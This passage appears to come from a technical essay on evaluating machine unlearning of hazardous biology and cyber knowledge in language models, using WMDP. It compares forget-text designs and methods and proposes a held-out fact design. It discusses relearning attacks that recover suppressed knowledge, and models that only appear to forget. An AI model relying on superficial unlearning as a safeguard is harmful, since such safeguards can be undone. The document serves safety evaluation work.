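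It doesn't settle whether a method has removed particular facts. The filters were deliberately broad, so these models missed much of the surrounding biology along with the tested facts, which may be part of why they relearn so slowly. A model that had lost only the facts would still have the background, so it might relearn them much faster even though they had been removed. Requiring an unlearned model to resist relearning for 10,000 steps is therefore too strict.

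O'Brien and colleagues have released the models, so an auditor can use them as the control that WMDP otherwise lacks. The auditor would apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, retrain both it and the filtered model on four fifths of WMDP-Deduped's biology questions, and test both on the remaining fifth in fill-in form. If the unlearned model scored much higher, it had probably kept some of the facts. The result would hold for that method on a fairly weak model, which they stopped training soon after it passed 50% on the biology questions. Testing a larger model would require a second training run on filtered text.

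## Writing forget text that matches the questions

Many of these difficulties come from the forget text. A developer who trains on 1,000 GitHub documents and tests on questions that most of them don't answer needs a coverage audit and several control runs to interpret the score. A developer who writes the forget text to match the questions can skip some of that work.

Writing forget text to match the questions is compatible with the goal of unlearning. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) note in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that when the aim is to remove a capability, the retain and forget sets are examples of what the model should and shouldn't be able to do, and need not come from its training data.

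Developers have used four kinds of forget text. The table orders them from the loosest match with the exam to the tightest.

| Forget text | Beekeeping example | What a lower exam score can show |
|---|---|---|
| Documents on the topic | A journal article about wax | The effect reached the exam, whether or not the article gave the answers |
| Questions and answers drawn from the documents | "What do bees build comb from?" with the answer "wax" | The same, with less difference in style between training and exam |
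| Plain sentences stating the tested facts | "Beeswax melts at about 63 °C." | The effect carried over from a statement of a fact to a question about it |
| The exam questions | The four-choice question on the melting point | The model fails the questions it trained on |

Further down the table, a low score is easier to trace to particular facts but is weaker evidence about facts that nobody wrote down.

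### Turning documents into questions

Easley and Farquhar rewrote the WMDP cyber documents as questions and answers before applying their method, LIRA. Many of the documents were GitHub pages copied as plain text, each with at most three meaningful sentences among the menus and buttons. Easley and Farquhar used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to estimate the probability that each document had useful content, and dropped those below 0.85. Gemini then wrote three to five question-and-answer pairs for each remaining document, and finally removed questions that made no sense without the document, such as one about the return value of "this function".

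RMU and gradient difference act on every token of a forget passage, so without cleaning, much of the training goes into text like "Sign in". Rewriting the forget and retain documents in the same form also keeps the model from telling them apart by style. In the standard biology setup, the forget text is research papers and the retain text is Wikipedia, so a method can satisfy both parts of the loss by teaching the model to recognize a research paper. If both are rewritten as short questions with short answers, the model has to distinguish them by subject.

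Rewriting doesn't add the missing facts, though. If the cyber documents answer only 10–15% of the exam, as the SHRED audit roughly estimates, questions written from them will cover no more of it. LIRA lowered Gemma 2 9B's cyber score by 21 points, from 58%. At 15% coverage, removing the covered answers could explain about 5 points of that drop if the model had scored as well on the covered questions as on the rest, and 11 if it had answered all of them correctly. At least 10 points must then have another cause. This is unsurprising, because LIRA trains against a classifier that detects whether an instruction belongs to the forget subject, and that training can affect the whole field.

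The text also still differs from the exam in format, since the pairs have no answer options or letters. The table shows the change in each measure for Gemma 2 9B. Accuracy is in percentage points, and the other two columns show prediction error.

| Method | WMDP cyber accuracy | Error on forget answers | Error on retain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | −1.1 | +35.5 | +1.9 |
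| RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 |

Gradient difference made the forget answers far less likely, yet the model still chose the right letter almost as often as before. RMU had nearly the opposite effect, with the model choosing the right letter much less often while the likelihood of the forget answers changed relatively little. Gradient difference therefore ranks first by error on the forget answers but last by exam score.

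Easley and Farquhar consider a low four-choice score necessary but not sufficient for successful unlearning. They think a method is superficial if it leaves the error on forget answers unchanged. They attribute the older methods' poor results partly to their own choice of retain questions, which cover harmless computing close to the forget subject and so reveal damage that MMLU would miss. They stopped each gradient-difference run when the error on retain answers passed 3, which is roughly when the model's writing became incoherent.

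### Stating the tested facts

A developer can make sure the forget text covers the test questions by writing it from the facts needed to answer them. Deeb and Roger had GPT-4o turn each four-choice question into a few plain statements, such as "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975", because unlearning is supposed to remove a fact regardless of how a question about it is worded.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* refines this approach. It starts from WMDP-Deduped and keeps only the questions whose answers are shorter than 60 characters and aren't "all of the above" or "none of the above". That leaves 189 biology and 298 cyber questions. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 simple sentences for each question, and the final forget text uses three of the 20. *RepSelect*, a 2026 paper by some of the same researchers, also uses three paraphrases per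 question, for a total of 567 in biology and 894 in cyber.

GPT-4.1 was prompted to write simply and add nothing unnecessary. Deeb and Roger's WMDP statements often continue with a general comment. A beekeeping version might read, "Beeswax melts at about 63 °C. This underscores the importance of careful temperature control when working with hive products." The second sentence contains no tested fact, but a method like gradient difference makes its words less likely too, and those words occur in all kinds of text. The CIR paper reports that leaving out such material greatly reduced the damage to other abilities. It gives no figures, and says that for most questions the two sets of sentences differed less than in its published example.

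Deeb and Roger ran a related test on the years of historical events. They applied gradient difference to the year alone instead of the whole sentence, and the results did not change significantly. The two findings may be compatible, because a short sentence about a date has little surplus text.

Even with lean text, an imprecise method may have little effect. CIR filters out directions common to many texts before it changes the weights, and it stops when the model's prediction error on Wikipedia text has risen by 0.1%. With the same limit and the same sentences, gradient difference and circuit breaking lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

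Using more than three sentences per question made unlearning worse. The paper's explanation is that GPT-4.1's first sentences were probably better than its later ones. That is plausible, since a model asked for twenty versions of one fact will run out of natural ways to phrase it. Repetition could also be the cause, if twenty sentences about beeswax mostly reinforce the training against the words "bees" and "wax". A developer could test the paper's explanation by training once on the first three sentences and once on the last three. If the last three worked as well, the quality of the later sentences would not be the problem.

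The wording of the forget text matters too. For Llama-3.2-1B, the weight changes for forgetting the capitals of France and Spain overlap by 84%. The CIR paper found much less overlap when the fact about France was stated in other languages:

| Language | Overlap with the English sentence |
|---|---|
| German | 54% |
| Spanish | 48% |
| Russian | 16% |
| Portuguese | 4% |

A different fact in the same English sentence pattern was therefore closer to the training target than the same fact in German. This result comes from one sentence and a small model, with ordinary updates that don't use CIR's filter. But it suggests that a model may fail on the trained wording and still retain the fact, so a developer who trains on three sentences has to test with different ones.

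A developer also needs to check what a paper means by "held-out". *RepSelect* holds out 95 biology questions from the attacker who retrains the model, but not from the unlearning, so scores on them give no evidence about whether unlearning spreads to facts that the forget text leaves out.

### Which method suits which text

Deeb and Roger compared several forms of forget text on WMDP-Deduped. GPT-4o's plain statements gave the best balance across methods. RMU did better than gradient difference when the text was on the right subject but did not necessarily contain the tested facts. Gradient difference did best when the forget text, the retraining and the test all used four-choice questions and its loss applied only to the answer. (RMU has no equivalent of that last setting, because it works on activations partway through the model.)

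Deeb and Roger suggest that RMU may generalize more than gradient difference. Topic suppression would produce the same result, because a method that makes a model fail on a whole subject doesn't need text that states the facts. Given how far RMU lowered scores on introductory virology, topic suppression probably explains much of the result.

A comparison that uses only one kind of forget text partly measures how well each method suits that text. Topic documents favor RMU, and four-choice questions favor gradient difference. SHRED, for example, looked weak on the WMDP cyber documents and strong on documents that contained the tested material. Researchers ranking methods should run each one on at least two kinds of forget text and report any change in the order.

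### Training on the exam

*EvoMU* uses the WMDP biology questions themselves as the forget set. A small language model proposes formulas for the unlearning loss, a program trains with each formula and scores the result, and the language model then proposes variations on the best ones. The formula it found for WMDP lowers the probability of the correct option relative to the original model and raises the probability of the retain answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 73% to 25%, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 65% to 53%.

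With this forget text, coverage is 100% and the form is identical, so a mismatch can't explain a small effect. But the score no longer measures whether forgetting carries over beyond the trained questions. A model could still know that beeswax melts at 63 °C, but recognize the question about it and choose another letter. The correct letters for all 1,273 questions take up about 2,500 bits, or about 320 characters of plain text, so even light training could store them. Something like this happened in Paul and colleagues' experiment, where forgetting hardly carried over from the trained questions to other questions about the same claims.

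*EvoMU* describes WMDP as a test of whether a method suppresses a capability rather than memorized text. WMDP can only test this if its questions are new to the model. The 12-point loss on MMLU, which also uses four options, is another reason for caution, because training against correct answer letters may have damaged the model's handling of the multiple-choice format. Asking the biology questions in open-ended form would help settle this.

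The benchmark used for scoring also guided the choice of formula, since each search tried 65 formulas and ranked them by an equal mix of forgetting and retained ability on that benchmark. *EvoMU* provides a check on this by applying a formula found on TOFU's invented authors to WMDP unchanged. This lowered biology accuracy to 33% and left MMLU at 62%. Part of the advantage on the forget score may therefore come from searching on the test, although the TOFU formula arguably struck a better balance between forgetting and retained ability.

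The paper's retraining test has a similar problem. It trains the unlearned model on a fifth of the forget set, about 255 questions, and tracks accuracy on WMDP biology. If the score includes those 255 questions, relearning only them would raise accuracy from 25% to 40%. With *EvoMU*'s method, accuracy stayed nearly flat for about 800 steps, which is a good sign. It then reached about the same level as with two rival methods. Leaving the 255 questions out of the score would show how much of that rise came from recovering knowledge the model wasn't retrained on.

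### Holding out both wordings and facts

When a model is trained to unlearn a topic using documents about it, it can be unclear whether those documents contained the facts being tested. Training on the exam questions instead makes it hard to tell whether anything changed beyond the model's answers to those questions. A developer can avoid both problems by writing forget text that covers only some of the facts, then testing the model with reworded questions about those facts and questions about facts the text never mentions.

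Suppose the beekeeping exam has 200 questions about independent facts, and the original model gets about 90% of them right. The developer splits the facts at random into 100 target facts and 100 untouched facts, writes three short sentences for each target fact, and searches these sentences to confirm that none gives away the answer to a question about an untouched fact. To test the target facts in new wordings, the developer uses their exam questions, along with fill-in sentences, open questions and perhaps a translation. The CIR procedure leaves 17 unused sentences per question, which could become fill-in tests after someone has checked them. The untouched facts need questions in the same forms.

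The retain text should also consist of short sentences, so that the model can't tell it from the forget text by style. Some of these sentences should mention the same subjects as the forget text. Easley and Farquhar suggest that RMU suits TOFU because it can learn to recognize the forgotten authors' names, and "beeswax" could likewise become a trigger if it occurred only in forget sentences. SUITE, the graded set of harmless questions, includes retain questions that share subjects with the forget text. But the untouched facts must also stay out of the retain text. Otherwise the developer would be training the model to keep them, and they would no longer measure how far the effect spreads by itself.

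The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of results.

| Trained sentences | Target facts in new wordings | Untouched facts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model completes them | Model answers | Model answers | The training was too weak |
| Model fails | Model answers | Model answers | The model lost a wording and kept the fact |
| Model fails | Model fails | Model answers | The effect is specific to the target facts |
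| Model fails | Model fails | Model fails | The model fails on the whole topic, or on everything |

A developer who claims to have removed particular facts needs the pattern in the third row, and must also rule out that the model is suppressing each fact separately. A developer who claims to have made the whole field unavailable needs the pattern in the fourth row, and the model must still give good answers to harmless questions about bees and to questions on other subjects. The two claims require opposite results on the untouched facts, so the developer should choose one before running the test.

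Real results will be mixed. If accuracy falls from 90% to 35% on the target facts and to 75% on the untouched ones, 40 of the 55 points lost on the target facts depend on what the forget text contained. The other 15 come from something broader, such as spillover between similar facts. With 100 questions in each group, the 40-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points. The developer can then repeat the experiment from the original model with the two groups swapped. Using every question once in each role cancels any difference in difficulty between the groups and narrows the margin to about 9 points.

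The developer can also run Deeb and Roger's retraining test on the target facts and score the model on the untouched facts again at the same time. If accuracy on the untouched facts recovers too, those facts were still in the model and unlearning had only suppressed the topic.

The design doesn't work for a skill such as reading assembly code, because no sentence states how to do it. For skills, the forget text has to be practice problems and the test has to use new problems. Lee and colleagues did this with a small model that had learned arithmetic, making it forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. All the problems came from one dataset of equations and word problems, so the model could not separate them by style. After unlearning with a method that makes predictions on forget text as uncertain as possible, the model's accuracy on new problems was 1.3% for multiplication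 and division and 80% for addition and subtraction. With RMU, it was 6.8% and 62%. A developer could similarly try to make a model forget how to read assembly code but keep its ability to read, for example, Python.

### What the matched design costs

The first drawback is that fewer questions remain. The limit on answer length cuts WMDP-Deduped from 785 questions to 487. The CIR paper then dropped questions on which Llama-3.1-8B did worse than chance, since a model can't forget what it doesn't know. That left 144 in biology and 203 in cyber, about a tenth of the number in the full WMDP sets. Splitting the 144 gives two groups of 72, and with groups that small, the margin in the beekeeping example would grow from 13 points to 15. Developing a method uses up more questions, and the paper set aside a fifth of its own for that.

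Choosing short answers also changes what the test measures. The CIR paper excluded long answers because they consist mostly of harmless words, which makes it hard to say which part the model should forget. But a procedure or an explanation rarely fits in 60 characters, so the test mostly covers names, numbers and commands. Procedures may matter more to an attacker, and a method that removes names well may have no effect on procedures. A developer could keep some long-answer questions as a separate test and have a person or another model grade the replies.

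Keeping only the questions that the original model gets right causes a smaller problem. Some of those answers are lucky guesses, so accuracy would fall on a second attempt even without unlearning. Researchers can avoid this by selecting questions with the answer options in one set of orders and scoring them with the options in a different set.

Writing the forget text from the exam also loses some of the evidence about generalization that Li and colleagues wanted from WMDP. Testing on the exam facts left out of that text recovers some of it. But the same people wrote both halves of the exam under the same rules, so a method could affect both halves and still miss other kinds of hazardous facts. Questions from independent experts would be a stronger test.

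The approach is also hard to scale from an experiment to a safeguard. According to the CIR paper, making a model safe across biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts than WMDP tests. The existing forget corpora consist mostly of harmless text. Better ones would take a lot of expert work, and publishing them would be a security risk, because a file of short, clear statements of hazardous facts would be more convenient for an attacker than 24,453 research papers. Many developers will therefore test a method on a few hundred carefully written facts and then apply it with a large document collection. Since RMU and gradient difference respond so differently to the two kinds of text, they would have to test the final model again.
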